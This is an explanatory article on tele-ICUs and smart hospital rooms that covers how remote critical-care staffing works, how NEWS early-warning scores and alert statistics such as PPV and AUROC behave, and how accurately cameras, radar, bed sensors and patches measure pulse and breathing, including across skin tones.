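# AI detection of patient deterioration in tele-ICUs and smart hospital rooms, and how people oversee it

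## What are a tele-ICU and a smart hospital room, and what is deterioration?

In a tele-ICU, critical-care doctors or nurses at another site use video and data links to monitor and help treat patients in an intensive care unit (ICU). A smart hospital room has built-in cameras, microphones or other sensors. Software analyses their output, and remote staff can see it. Hospitals use both, often with algorithms that analyse the patient's record, to catch deterioration early. Deterioration here means a worsening that leads to an event such as intubation (placing a breathing tube), drugs to support blood pressure, transfer to intensive care, cardiac arrest or death. Many patients show measurable signs of trouble for hours before such an event, and these systems are meant to detect those signs early enough for staff to respond.

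### One night on a ward

An invented patient, a man of 68, is on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation. At 22:00 a nurse counts his breaths, measures his blood oxygen with a finger sensor, takes his blood pressure, pulse and temperature, and checks that he is alert. Nurses call this set of checks "observations". His are close to normal, so the next set is due in six hours, at 04:00.

Around midnight an infection in his abdomen turns into sepsis, in which the body's response to infection damages its organs. By 01:00 he is breathing faster, his pulse has passed 100 and he has a mild fever. He looks asleep. The nurse, who has seven other patients, glances in and moves on. At 04:00 she checks his vital signs and finds his blood pressure falling. She calls for help, a doctor covering several wards arrives half an hour later, and the patient gets fluids and antibiotics. At 07:00 he goes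 to intensive care for drugs to support his blood pressure.

Nobody in this story broke a rule, but for three hours a set of observations would have raised concern and nobody took one. Finding a doctor took another half hour. The first delay would be unlikely in intensive care, where sensors on the patient continuously feed a bedside monitor that sounds an alarm when a measurement crosses a set limit. Staff there instead have too many numbers, from machines that use different formats and have unsynchronized clocks.

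A better sensor could have counted his breaths at 01:00, but a person or software would still have had to recognise the pattern, and a person would have had to go to the bed and treat him. An algorithm can predict badly from correct measurements, and a correct prediction doesn't help the patient if nobody acts on it. Evidence that one step works is therefore not evidence that the next one does.

### How a tele-ICU works

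In The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, critical-care doctors Graham and Peltan trace the tele-ICU to a 1982 account of a seven-bed inner-city ICU linked by television to specialists at the University Hospitals of Cleveland. Little followed for nearly twenty years, until Johns Hopkins Hospital set up continuous remote monitoring of a surgical ICU that had no critical-care specialist of its own. Cheaper equipment, electronic records and a national shortage of specialists then drove rapid growth.

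In the most common design, one remote centre, or hub, serves ICUs in several hospitals. It is staffed by critical-care doctors and nurses, sometimes with pharmacists and respiratory therapists. UW Health (2021), the University of Wisconsin's hospital system, described a large room in a Madison office building from which its staff covered eight ICUs in seven hospitals, 24 hours a day. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for military veterans, has a larger system. Two hubs, with smaller satellite hubs, serve about 30% of its ICUs, according to *The STS case study*, a paper on methods for studying how hospitals adopt new practices. In 2016 one of those hubs took on eight ICUs, mostly small and in isolated rural hospitals. It provided continuous monitoring, remote doctors on nights and weekends, and help for the hospitals' emergency departments on request. When algorithms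 in the monitoring software alert the hub's staff to a possible problem such as sepsis, the staff review the patient's data and then contact the ICU.

Other programmes offer much less, and the remote doctor may be available only at night or only when someone calls. UPMC's *Critical Care Telemedicine Services* describes a service that staff call when they need a specialist. The Pittsburgh-based hospital system started it in March 2020, when some of its hospitals were filling with ventilated patients and did not always have a specialist in the ICU overnight. In a call-only service, a patient gets no help from the hub if the bedside staff have not noticed the decline, because nobody has asked for it.

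Remote specialists may not watch patients continuously even when a tele-ICU receives data continuously. Cavalcante, Cavalcante and colleagues (2026), in *Tele-ICU platform model*, connected the monitors and ventilators of 30 beds in three Brazilian ICUs to a web dashboard, which received new readings about once a second, day and night. The remote specialist could see heart tracings, ventilator pressures and flows, laboratory results and scans on one screen, and could freeze a waveform and measure it while talking to the local team. But the specialists and local team reviewed patients together in scheduled video rounds, planned twice a week for up to an hour each. The rounds actually took a median of 3 hours 39 minutes per ICU per week, and the local team joined them from a meeting room, away from the bedside.

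Hospitals give remote staff different levels of authority over patient care. Graham and Peltan distinguish remote clinicians who act as the patient's main doctor, those who share the job with the bedside team, and those who only advise. Depending on their role, they either phone a recommendation to the ward or enter orders directly into the patient's electronic record. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reports that some tele-ICU staff also coordinate a patient's care during transport so that the crew can attend to the patient and family. The same article says some hospitals started a tele-ICU and later shut it down because bedside staff resisted sharing control of their patients.

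The name also covers two staffing arrangements. The remote doctor may support doctors already on the unit, or there may be no doctor on the unit. Chicago News Weekly's *Pronounced dead by a remote doctor* (2026), a repost of an NBC Chicago report, describes the case of a 26-year-old dental student who died in a Connecticut ICU in 2024. His father's lawsuit alleges that no doctor saw him in person there until his heart stopped, and state investigators found that the hospital had failed to ensure that its patients had an assigned physician. Two Chicago-area hospital systems told the reporters that their ICUs keep doctors on site and use remote ones mainly for second opinions in rural locations. According to the report, no industry-wide rules govern the practice.

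A remote doctor can miss signs that a doctor at the bedside would notice. In *Being there*, an essay prompted by the same death, Johns Hopkins physician Chatterjee (2026) gives the examples of a patient who looks worse than their numbers and a ventilator working against the patient's own breathing half an hour before its alarm sounds. Chatterjee calls tele-ICU care substandard compared with a trained clinician at the bedside, but grants that it is better than nothing on some nights and in some places. Many small hospitals face that choice between a tele-ICU and nothing. *Policy Considerations for National Virtual Hospitals*, a review, reports mixed findings on whether tele-ICUs reduce deaths.

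### How many beds have remote cover

The best-founded US figures are several years old. Graham and Peltan report that at least 18% of hospitals and 28% of ICU beds had access to a tele-ICU by 2018, based on the American Hospital Association's annual survey. The 28% includes every ICU bed in a hospital that reported having the service, whether or not remote staff were watching that bed.

Other estimates are both higher and lower. *Telemedicine Intensive Care Unit (Tele-ICU) Implementation During COVID-19*, a review, reports that the share grew from under 8% of beds in 2010 to about 25% in 2018, while *Telemedicine in Intensive Care Units*, the protocol for another review, puts it at roughly 15%. Chatterjee writes of "up to a third" of beds. Michael Ries, who led a large tele-ICU programme in Chicago, told NBC Chicago in 2026 that up to 20% of ICUs use remote providers, which is a share of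 units rather than beds. Fierce Healthcare's *Yale New Haven Health hospital's tele-ICU model highlighted in wrongful death lawsuit* gives 18% of beds for 2018, probably the survey's figure for hospitals misreported as a figure for beds.

A reasonable guess for 2026 is that tele-ICUs cover between a quarter and a third of beds, though the true figure could be higher. *Inside the Troubling Rise of TeleICUs* (Semuels, 2026) reports that more hospitals are turning to remote critical-care doctors as they struggle with costs. However, the expense of a full programme discourages adoption. Graham and Peltan cite an estimate by Philips, which sells such systems, that installation costs $50,000 to $100,000 per bed and clinical staff cost another $1 million to $2 million per 100 beds.

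### What makes a hospital room "smart"

A tele-ICU is a way of staffing intensive care. Hornick (2026), in *Hospital length of stay falls after tele-ICU implementation in safety-net hospitals*, quotes Chidinma Chima-Melton, the head of a tele-ICU company, who says it is "not simply a camera in a patient's room" but a model of care. A smart hospital room is closer to a camera connected to software, which might estimate a patient's breathing rate from chest movement or recognise that the patient is climbing out of bed.

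A tele-ICU and a smart room can each exist without the other. A tele-ICU can run on ordinary bedside monitors and a video link that a nurse switches on when needed, with no software analyzing the video. Hospitals have begun to install smart rooms on ordinary wards, where the person watching the output remotely may be a nurse without critical-care training or the authority to order treatment. Where a hospital has both, staff at the tele-ICU hub interpret the measurements from the room.

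Few wards are monitored by a tele-ICU, though hubs sometimes cover patients outside intensive care. Yale New Haven Health, a Connecticut hospital system, has piloted remote screening of non-ICU patients whose blood shows raised lactate, a possible sign that tissues are short of oxygen. That screening would have missed the man on the surgical ward until someone drew his blood. An algorithm reading his electronic record would have had no new data between 22:00 and 04:00. A room sensor that accurately counted his breaths every few minutes could have filled that gap.

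### Deterioration as something researchers can count

Whether a patient is getting worse is a judgement, so researchers test warning systems against events with a recorded date and time, such as insertion of a breathing tube, the start of a drip, transfer to intensive care or cardiac arrest. Each study chooses its own events and time window, for instance any of these events within 24 hours of the warning.

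The choice of event affects a system's measured accuracy, so two systems tested against different events cannot be ranked by their published figures. Death is unmistakable, but it comes late, and some patients who die on a ward were expected to die there. Transfer to intensive care comes earlier and is far more common, but it depends partly on whether a bed is free and how cautious the local doctors are. Treatment can also make a correct warning look false. If a warning at 01:00 had led doctors to give the man antibiotics and he had recovered on the ward, no event would have followed, and a simple tally would have recorded the warning as a false alert.

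When a patient outside intensive care deteriorates, hospitals usually send a rapid response team, staff with critical-care skills who go to the bedside before the patient's heart stops. British hospitals often call this service critical care outreach, and Australian hospitals often call the team a medical emergency team. The team ranges from a single specialist nurse to a group with a doctor and a respiratory therapist. It examines the patient, starts treatment and helps decide whether to move them. The team comes only when someone calls, so hospitals give ward staff explicit criteria for calling. The criterion is often an early warning score, a number computed from vital signs that rises with the risk of deterioration.

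### Adding up a NEWS score

The best-known score of this kind is NEWS, the National Early Warning Score, which the Royal College of Physicians in London introduced in 2012 and revised in 2017. The nurse gives each observation 0 to 3 points depending on how far it is from normal, adds 2 if the patient is on extra oxygen, and sums the points. The highest possible total is 20. The last column below shows the invented patient's values at 04:00.

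| Observation | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | Patient at 04:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer; 25 or more | 24 → 2 |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | 96 or more | 94–95 | 92–93 | 91 or less | 93 → 2 |
| Extra oxygen | No | – | Yes | – | No → 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less; 220 or more | 98 → 2 |
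| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50; 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less; 131 or more | 114 → 2 |
| Consciousness | Alert | – | – | Newly confused or not fully awake | Alert → 0 |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0; 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less | 38.6 → 1 |
| **Total** | | | | | **9** |

(Doctors use a different oxygen scale for some patients with chronic lung disease, whose normal saturation is lower.)

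A total of 7 or more requires an emergency response and continuous monitoring. A total of 5 or 6 requires an urgent review and observations at least hourly, and a single observation worth 3 points also requires hourly checks. If the total is 1 to 4, the next observations are due in four to six hours. At 22:00 the man scored 1, for a pulse of 92, so the six-hour wait was within the rules. If anyone had measured him at 01:00, they would have found 21 breaths a minute (2 points), a saturation of 95% (1), a pulse of 104 (1) and a temperature of 38.2 °C (1), with his blood pressure still normal. His total of 5 would have required an urgent review three hours earlier.

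A nurse can do this sum on paper, which is much of the score's appeal. But this simplicity means NEWS doesn't account for age, diagnosis, blood tests or trends in the measurements. For example, a pulse that climbs from 92 to 110 in an hour scores one point throughout.

### Measuring how good a warning is

Suppose a hospital tests a warning system on 1,000 observation periods, each a fixed stretch of one patient's stay. Deterioration follows 20 of them. The system gives a warning in 80% of those 20 periods and no warning in 90% of the other 980.

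| | Deterioration followed | No deterioration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alert | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The 80% is the system's sensitivity, the share of real events that it flagged beforehand (16 of 20). The 90% is its specificity, the share of uneventful periods in which it gave no alert (882 of 980). A nurse who receives an alert wants to know how likely this patient is to deteriorate. That is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that preceded a real event. Here it is 16 of 114, or 14%, so staff get about six false alerts for every true one.

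The system gives false alerts in only a small share of uneventful periods, but those periods outnumber events by 49 to 1, so false alerts outnumber true ones. If 200 of the 1,000 periods had ended in deterioration, the same system would have given 160 true alerts and 80 false ones, a PPV of 67%. This is one reason a score that works well among very sick patients can perform poorly on a general ward.

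In this example, better specificity would raise the PPV much more than better sensitivity. Perfect sensitivity would add only four true alerts and raise the PPV to 17%. Raising specificity from 90% to 99% would cut the false alerts from 98 to about 10 and raise the PPV to 62%. Accuracy, the share of periods that a system classifies correctly, is close to useless here because a system that never gave an alert would be right 98% of the time, compared with 90% for the system in the table.

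Most algorithms produce a risk score, and the hospital chooses the threshold at which it triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more events but causes more false alerts. To compare algorithms without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a patient who deteriorates is scored higher than one who does not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Because it compares one patient from each group, the AUROC does not depend on how rare deterioration is, so it does not show the problem in the table. The system above produces six false alerts for each true one, but still has an apparently good AUROC of 0.85 when treated as a two-level score (alert or no alert).

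The remaining measure is lead time, the interval between an alert and the event it predicts. For the man who went to intensive care at 07:00, an alert at 01:00 would have had a lead time of six hours, and the score at 04:00 had a lead time of three. Many studies would also count an alert at 06:55 as a true positive, although the team was already preparing to move him by then.

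## How do cameras, radar, bed sensors and patches measure vital signs, and how accurately?

To close gaps like the six hours between the surgical patient's observations, a hospital could point a camera at him, mount a radar unit above his bed, slide a sensor under his mattress or stick a patch to his chest. These devices mainly measure pulse and breathing, though cameras can also track movement and posture.

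Researchers check these sensors by comparing their readings with those of a trusted device running at the same time. For pulse, that device is usually an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the chest. Breathing is harder to check. Most hospital monitors measure it by passing a weak current between the same electrodes and tracking how the electrical resistance changes as the chest expands. Movement distorts this measurement as well as the new sensor's, so when the two disagree about breathing, the monitor is sometimes wrong.

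### From skin colour to a pulse rate

Each heartbeat pushes a little extra blood into the vessels of the face. Blood absorbs green light strongly, so the skin briefly reflects slightly less of it. The change is too small to see, but software can detect it by averaging thousands of pixels. Engineers call this remote photoplethysmography (rPPG). The clip on a patient's finger works the same way, but with its own light against the skin. Moço, Stuijk and de Haan (2018), in *New insights into the origin of remote PPG signals*, compared simulations of light in skin with measurements on fingertips and concluded that cameras do pick up pulsing arterial blood, although some researchers had doubted that the signal comes from changes in blood volume.

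Cramer, van Esch and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical validation of video-based vital sign monitoring in the intensive care unit*, got from a video to a pulse rate in four steps:

1. Find the face in the picture.
2. Average the red, green and blue values of its pixels, so that each frame yields three numbers.
3. Combine the three numbers into one signal that keeps the pulse and suppresses changes in lighting and small movements.
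4. Take 60 seconds of that signal, split it into its component frequencies with a Fourier transform, and read off the strongest. A peak at 1.4 cycles per second means 84 beats per minute.

The third step uses the plane-orthogonal-to-skin method, which Wang, den Brinker, Stuijk and de Haan published in 2017. *iPhys* (2019), an open toolbox of camera methods, gives it in a short form. The software works through the video in windows of 1.6 seconds, long enough to hold a full heartbeat at any rate above about 38 a minute, and moves each window forward by one frame. Within a window it divides each colour by its own average. Call the results r, g and b. Then:

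X = g − b

Y = −2r + g + b

S = X + (σ(X) / σ(Y)) × Y

Here σ is a signal's standard deviation (how much it varies) over the window, and S is the pulse signal. The software adds the overlapping windows together to make one continuous trace.

An example with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose the skin's average values are 200 for red, 125 for green and 100 for blue, and that X varies a quarter as much as Y, so the ratio in the last line is 0.25.

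| What happens | Change in r | Change in g | Change in b | X | Y | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lights dim by 1% | −1.0% | −1.0% | −1.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Glare adds 1 unit to each colour | +0.5% | +0.8% | +1.0% | −0.2 | +0.8 | 0 |
| The heart beats | −0.1% | −0.3% | −0.2% | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.175 |

Dimmer light lowers all three colours by the same percentage. The coefficients in X and in Y each sum to zero, so the change disappears from both. X and Y lie in a plane at right angles to the direction in which skin gets brighter or darker, which gives the method its name. Glare appears when the head turns and a shiny patch of skin reflects the lamp directly. It adds white light, which raises blue by the largest percentage because skin reflects little blue. Glare therefore pushes X and Y in opposite directions, while a heartbeat pushes them in the same direction. Scaling Y to the size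 of X and adding the two cancels the glare and keeps the pulse.

In a real window the pulse and the glare are mixed, so the ratio is a compromise and some glare remains. No ratio helps much when the patient rolls over or a nurse leans across the bed. The fourth step adds another problem, because a Fourier transform always has a strongest frequency, even when the signal contains no pulse. If some rhythmic movement is stronger than the pulse, the software reports the rate of the movement.

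### Breathing, and cameras that work in the dark

Cameras measure breathing mostly from movement. Software tracks the chest as it rises and falls and calculates the breathing rate from that rhythm. This doesn't require bare skin, but the camera needs a view of the chest, and the patient has to be otherwise fairly still.

An ordinary colour camera also needs light, and hospital rooms are often dark when monitoring matters. Near-infrared cameras work in the dark, using a lamp whose light patients can't see. But their pulse signal is weaker because haemoglobin, the red pigment in blood, absorbs less near-infrared than visible light, according to the review *Unobtrusive Sensing at Home Towards Healthcare 5.0*. Thermal cameras record heat and can detect the warming and cooling around the nostrils with each breath, as long as the patient faces the camera and isn't wearing a mask.

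Depth cameras measure the distance to each point in the picture, commonly by timing reflected infrared light. They are well suited to measuring breathing because the chest moves towards and away from the camera. In *Camera-based respiratory rate monitoring in unmodified neonatal intensive care*, Grafton, Thomson and colleagues (2026) compared colour, infrared and depth images of premature babies who lay uncovered and mostly still for an hour. With the same measuring points on the chest and the same later processing for each image type, the average error was 10.1 breaths per minute from colour, 3.8 from infrared and 2.1 from depth.

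Their own method did better, with an error of 0.5. It estimates where the baby's shoulders and hips are, lays a 12-by-12 grid over the upper chest and records the average depth in each of the 144 squares. The chest movements can be smaller than a millimetre. Parts of the chest can also move in opposite directions during a breath, so averaging all the squares would cancel some of the motion. The software therefore sorts the squares into six groups with similar movement and keeps the group whose movement is most concentrated between 20 and 100 cycles a minute. It then counts the troughs in that group's signal.

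### Adults in intensive care

Makers intend camera monitoring mainly for ordinary wards, but Cramer and colleagues tested it in the ICU of a hospital in Eindhoven because abnormal vital signs are common in ICU patients. They filmed 35 patients for up to 24 hours each with a single colour camera at the foot of the bed, about two metres from the face. Twenty-four patients had just had planned heart surgery, and the rest had respiratory failure or shock. The cameras ran for 684 hours, and about two thirds of that time was usable. The researchers excluded periods when the patient was out of view, when staff had switched the camera off for privacy, and when the room was too dark. They kept readings that movement had spoiled and readings from patients with oxygen masks or feeding tubes on their faces.

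| | Heart rate | Breathing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average in these patients, per minute | 81 | 16 |
| Bias (average difference from the monitor) | 2.1 | −2.4 |
| Limits of agreement | −33.6 to 37.7 | −14.3 to 9.5 |
| Readings close to the monitor's | 81.9% within 5 beats | 63.5% within 3 breaths |
| Readings within 10% of the monitor's | 84.5% | 50.8% |

The limits of agreement are the range that should contain about 95% of the differences between camera and monitor. For a patient with a true heart rate of 80, the camera could show anything from 46 to 118. (This assumes the monitor's reading was subtracted from the camera's, which the paper doesn't specify. If it was the reverse, the range is 42 to 114.) On NEWS, a pulse of 80 scores 0 points, 46 scores 1 and 118 scores 2, so a stable patient could appear to have a slow heart rate at one moment and a fast one the next.

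Despite these wide limits, four in five readings were within 5 beats of the monitor. Both figures are correct because the errors were far from a bell curve. If they had followed one, limits this wide would have put only about 22% of readings within 5 beats. The camera was usually nearly right but sometimes very wrong, as expected of a method that reports the strongest frequency whatever its source. In principle this helps, because a few large errors are easier to spot and discard than a constant moderate one.

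The camera measures breathing less accurately. It could read a true rate of 16 breaths a minute as anything from 2 to 26, or from 7 to 30 if the camera and reference readings were subtracted in the opposite order. Both ranges run from dangerously slow to dangerously fast. Small errors also matter, because 21 breaths a minute score 2 points on NEWS and 20 score none. More than a third of the camera's readings were off by more than 3 breaths a minute.

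Cramer and colleagues argue that most of the heart-rate errors would not have changed anyone's treatment. They sorted the readings by likely consequence, and 99.3% fell into the two harmless categories. But the sorting was lenient because it treated any heart rate from 40 to 100 as normal. A reading of 55 in a patient whose heart was beating 95 times a minute counted as harmless, although an early warning should detect a rise from 55 to 95. About one heart-rate reading in eight was more than 20% off. On the same test, 12.5% of breathing readings fell into categories that could mislead staff. Nearly half of those were in the worst category, where the camera and monitor readings indicated opposite problems, such as slow breathing instead of fast.

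The researchers then looked for what made a reading unreliable, which for heart rate meant a difference of more than 5 beats or 10%. Substantial movement multiplied the odds of an unreliable heart rate reading by 2.8, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) by 2.2, and a heart rate above 100 by 1.8. Norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, multiplied the odds by 1.9 at lower doses and 2.6 at higher ones. For breathing, only movement mattered. Slight movement multiplied the odds of an unreliable reading by 3.5 and substantial movement by 7.8.

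Several of these conditions, such as restlessness and a fast or irregular pulse, are also signs of a patient in trouble. Norepinephrine probably weakens the signal by narrowing blood vessels so that less blood reaches the skin, and the body narrows the same vessels on its own when blood pressure is falling. A camera may therefore work worst in the patients who most need it. Cramer and colleagues suggest that software could treat a fading signal as a warning. That is plausible but untested, and a dim room or a turned head would also make the signal fade.

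### Fewer readings or worse readings

An earlier study from Oxford reported much better accuracy. *Non-contact physiological monitoring of post-operative patients in the intensive care unit* (Jorge, Villarroel and colleagues, 2022) covered 15 patients, who were filmed for an average of 15.6 hours each after major planned surgery. The limits of agreement were −6.4 to 2.5 beats per minute for heart rate and −6.6 to 3.9 breaths per minute for breathing rate. If a patient's true heart rate were 80, the camera reading would usually be within about 6 beats per minute of it.

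Most of the improvement probably comes from the data the researchers discarded. Their software gave no reading when the video signal was poor, so they had a heart rate for only 53% of the time the reference monitor was working properly, and a breathing rate for 63%. The share varied widely between patients. One had a camera heart rate for 24% of the recording and another for 64%. Staff also covered the camera with an opaque blind during washing and similar care, which took up 31 of the 234 hours.

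The camera produced a heart rate for 54% of the usable time during the day and 52% at night, so darkness made little difference. It produced a breathing rate more often at night (66% against 59%), perhaps because sleeping patients lie still.

Other studies that measured under favourable conditions also report small errors. In *Non-contact vital-sign monitoring of patients undergoing haemodialysis treatment*, Villarroel, Jorge and colleagues (2020) filmed 40 kidney patients. The average heart-rate error was 2.8 beats per minute for a little over 65% of the time the patients were stable. *Clinical validation of non-contact vital signs in an emergency department setting* (Padaki, Zarzour and colleagues, 2026) reports even smaller errors from a Texas emergency department, where the cameras captured a heart rate in 83% of attempts.

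A camera that gives a good reading half the time would still be a large improvement for a ward that now measures vital signs every six hours, provided the gaps are short and scattered. It would add much less if the gaps clustered in the hour when a patient becomes restless and pale. One episode in the Oxford recordings is encouraging, though it is a single case picked out afterwards. A patient deteriorated while the wired breathing sensor was disconnected and staff had counted breaths only once, but the camera kept giving frequent, plausible heart and breathing rates.

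### Twenty-four hours in an incubator

Most camera studies of babies have used recordings of a few minutes, chosen for a clear view. Grafton and colleagues recorded 20 premature babies at Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge for about 24 hours each, using a depth camera on the incubator. Care continued as usual. Parents took the babies out to hold them, and nurses covered the babies with blankets and moved the camera when they needed to.

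Excluding periods when someone was handling the baby, the camera had a usable breathing signal 57.8% of the time. When the camera and the bedside monitor both had a usable signal, their readings differed by an average of 1.4 breaths per minute. Blankets and movement reduced how often the camera's signal was usable more than they reduced its accuracy. The signal was usable 70% of the time when the baby was still and uncovered, and 49% of the time when the baby was active under a blanket.

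The wired monitor had a usable signal 57.9% of the time, almost the same as the camera. This doesn't show that the two are equally good, because the researchers set the quality thresholds for both devices to aim for about 60%. Stricter thresholds would have given fewer readings and smaller errors. The two devices tended to fail at different times, and at least one had a usable signal 75% of the time, so a camera could fill some of the monitor's gaps. But the babies would still need electrodes, which can damage their fragile skin.

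The camera's main weakness was slow breathing. When the monitor showed fewer than 25 breaths a minute, far below normal for a newborn, the average error rose to 7.6 breaths a minute and the camera gave usable readings only a quarter of the time. The study had only three hours of such data, and the monitor may have been wrong for some of that time. The study did not test whether the camera could detect pauses in breathing, which are common and dangerous in premature babies. Errors were also larger in babies under 1,000 grams, whose chests move less, and in those receiving air under pressure to help them breathe.

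### Darker skin

All of Cramer's patients had skin of type I or II on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (very fair) to VI (very dark). So did 14 of the 15 patients in Oxford, and the other was type III. Results can be expected to be worse in people with darker skin because melanin, the skin's pigment, absorbs light on its way to the blood vessels and again on its way out. Less of the light that reaches the camera then carries the pulse, while reflection from the skin's surface stays the same, so the pulse is harder to distinguish from noise.

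The best direct evidence comes from a Google study of phone users, *Passive Heart Rate Monitoring During Smartphone Use in Everyday Life* (Liao, Di Achille and colleagues, 2025). The phone filmed its owner's face for eight seconds after each unlocking. The software estimated the heart rate, scored its confidence in each estimate and discarded those with low scores. The 101 people in the main test also wore an ECG chest strap for reference. About a third of them were in the darkest skin-tone group.

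| Skin tone | Videos that gave a reading | Average error per person |
|---|---|---|
| Lightest group | 58% | 5.0% |
| Middle group | 45% | 5.1% |
| Darkest group | 25% | 7.8% |

At a heart rate of 80 beats per minute, the error is about 4 beats in the group with the lightest skin and 6 in the group with the darkest. Liao and colleagues had decided beforehand to count a gap of less than 5 percentage points between groups as equitable, and the result met that target. The share of videos that gave a reading is more worrying, because it was less than half as high for people with the darkest skin as for those with the lightest. Phone owners in the study uploaded around 230 videos a day, so there were still plenty of readings. On a ward, the same filter would leave longer gaps in the monitoring of patients with dark skin, and the hospital would not notice if it looked only at the average error.

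The groups may also have differed in their phones, lighting and activity, which could explain some of the difference. Hospital cameras may well do worse, because these participants were 38 years old on average and held the camera close to their faces, and Google had deliberately trained the software on many people with very dark skin. Older methods had a larger gap. Liao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis of existing methods and datasets in which the average error was about 3.4 beats for skin types I to V and 13.6 for type VI. They also cite *Evaluation of biases in remote photoplethysmography methods* (Dasari, Prakash and colleagues, 2021), which tested earlier methods on a more varied population. Overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out, leaving an average error of about 1 beat, but the standard deviation of the errors was 11 beats.

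There is very little evidence from patients with darker skin. *Accurate and Reliable Assessment of Heart Rate in Real-Life Clinical Settings* covers 963 patients, but only 13 had skin of type V or VI, and its favourable conclusion is limited to types I to IV. In *Video-based heart rate monitoring across a range of skin pigmentations*, Addison, Jacquel and colleagues (2017) found typical errors of about 2 beats per minute across the full range of skin types, but they tested only ten healthy volunteers in a laboratory. All four researchers worked for Medtronic, which makes patient monitors.

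Reanalysing old videos won't show whether accuracy differs by skin tone. *SAMA* (2026), which tests a new heart-rate method on five public video collections, reports that none of them could support such a comparison. Only one collection included skin types, and the available part of it contained two people. Estimates of skin tone from the videos mostly reflected how bright the picture was. Researchers therefore have to measure skin tone with an instrument at the time of filming.

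Depth cameras may avoid the problem for breathing, because they measure distance instead of colour. In the Cambridge study, the average error was smaller for the four babies from minority ethnic backgrounds (1.1 breaths) than for the whole group (1.4). Four babies are too few to rule out a difference, and the researchers ask for a more diverse study.

### Radar

A radar unit sends out radio waves and compares the returning wave with the one it sent. If the chest moves a distance d towards the unit, the round trip shortens by 2d and the phase of the returning wave shifts by 4πd/λ, where λ is the wavelength. At a wavelength of 5 millimetres, a movement of 1 millimetre shifts the phase by 144 degrees, which is easy to detect. Breathing moves the chest by several millimetres, but a heartbeat moves it by less than a millimetre, perhaps 0.2 millimetres, which would shift the phase by 29 degrees.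 Radar measures breathing more easily than pulse because the software has to separate the small movement of the heartbeat from the larger movement of breathing.

Radar waves pass through clothing and bedding, and the unit works in the dark without taking pictures. But the waves reflect off anyone in the beam, so if a visitor sits by the bed or a nurse leans over it, the unit picks up both people's chest movements. It can separate them if the two people are at clearly different distances from it. Otherwise, it may report a mixture or the wrong person's breathing.

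Ritter-Herschbach, Hofstetter and colleagues (2026), in *Radar-Based Contactless Monitoring in Different Inpatient Nursing Care Settings*, installed 16 radar units on a geriatric ward and a dialysis unit of a German university hospital for four weeks. They studied whether nurses could and would use the system, and they report no accuracy figures. In the geriatric ward, getting a patient's pulse and breathing rate took an average of 20 seconds with the radar and 134 seconds by hand. One nurse did all 31 timings, and 7 of them involved a delay, usually because the system was not showing current values. The actual time saved is also smaller because radar doesn't measure blood pressure, so someone still has to go to the bed with a cuff.

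Nurses on the geriatric ward were keen on the radar, but the dialysis nurses were much less enthusiastic. The geriatric nurses could check on patients at night without waking them, and one said that without the device nobody would measure breathing at night at all. Dialysis can disrupt circulation quickly, and the dialysis nurses were used to an ECG that changed with every beat. The radar showed them a static number, with no sign of when it had last changed. They also compared its readings with those from their own monitors, found large differences and lost interest. On both wards, the position of the bed or the sensor could interrupt the readings, and a nurse then had to walk to the bedside to find out why.

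### Sensors under the mattress

When the heart ejects blood towards the head, the body recoils slightly towards the feet. Breathing shifts the body's weight more slowly and by a larger amount. A pressure-sensitive strip or air-filled pad under the mattress picks up both movements. Software separates them by frequency, because breathing usually repeats 10 to 30 times a minute and the heartbeat 50 to 120. The same recoil makes the head bob, and *iPhys* includes a camera method that tracks this movement. The method keeps only movements between 0.7 and 2.5 cycles per second, or 42 to 150 beats per minute. A heart rate of 170 would fall outside that range, and any sensor that filters its signal this way has a similar limit.

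A bed sensor requires nothing of the patient, but it takes no measurements while the patient is out of bed, such as during an afternoon in a chair. The signal goes flat when the patient gets up, as it would if breathing and heartbeat had stopped, but sensors that register weight can tell the two apart. The sensor also picks up anyone else on the bed, so a visitor sitting on the edge of the mattress can interfere with the signal. So can the rhythmic pump in a mattress that shifts air around to prevent pressure sores.

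Trials of contact-free sensors are often too small or too easy to show how well the devices would work overnight on a ward. *Evaluation of a Novel Contactless Electrical Impedance Device*, a pilot study of a card-shaped sensor, had five patients, four of them on ventilators, which tend to make breathing regular and easy to count. *Non-contact monitoring of agitation and use of a sheltering device*, a study of a monitor for emergency patients with dementia, first tested the equipment on six healthy people for two hours. The device's readings accounted for 84% of the variation in their breathing rate on a standard monitor in the first hour but only 6% in the second, a drop that a one-hour test would have missed.

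### Patches and other wearables

Like a bedside monitor, a chest patch can record the heart's electrical signal, using two electrodes. It derives breathing from the chest's electrical resistance or from a motion sensor. Other wearables shine light into the skin, as a finger clip does, and some also estimate blood oxygen.

ECG has a clear advantage for measuring pulse because skin pigment does not affect it. *Robust Prediction of Cardiorespiratory Signals from a Multimodal Physiological System* describes an upper-arm device with several kinds of sensor. Its ECG had an average heart-rate error of 0.6 beats per minute across all skin tones. Its green-light sensor was the next most accurate in people with light and medium skin, but the least accurate in people with dark skin. Good evidence on how pigment affects pulse readings is scarce, even for widely used devices. In *Impact of Skin Pigmentation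 on Pulse Oximetry Blood Oxygenation*, Singh, Bennett and colleagues (2024) found 23 studies of how skin colour affects oxygen readings, but only four studies, with 176 people in total, of how it affects pulse rates from wearables.

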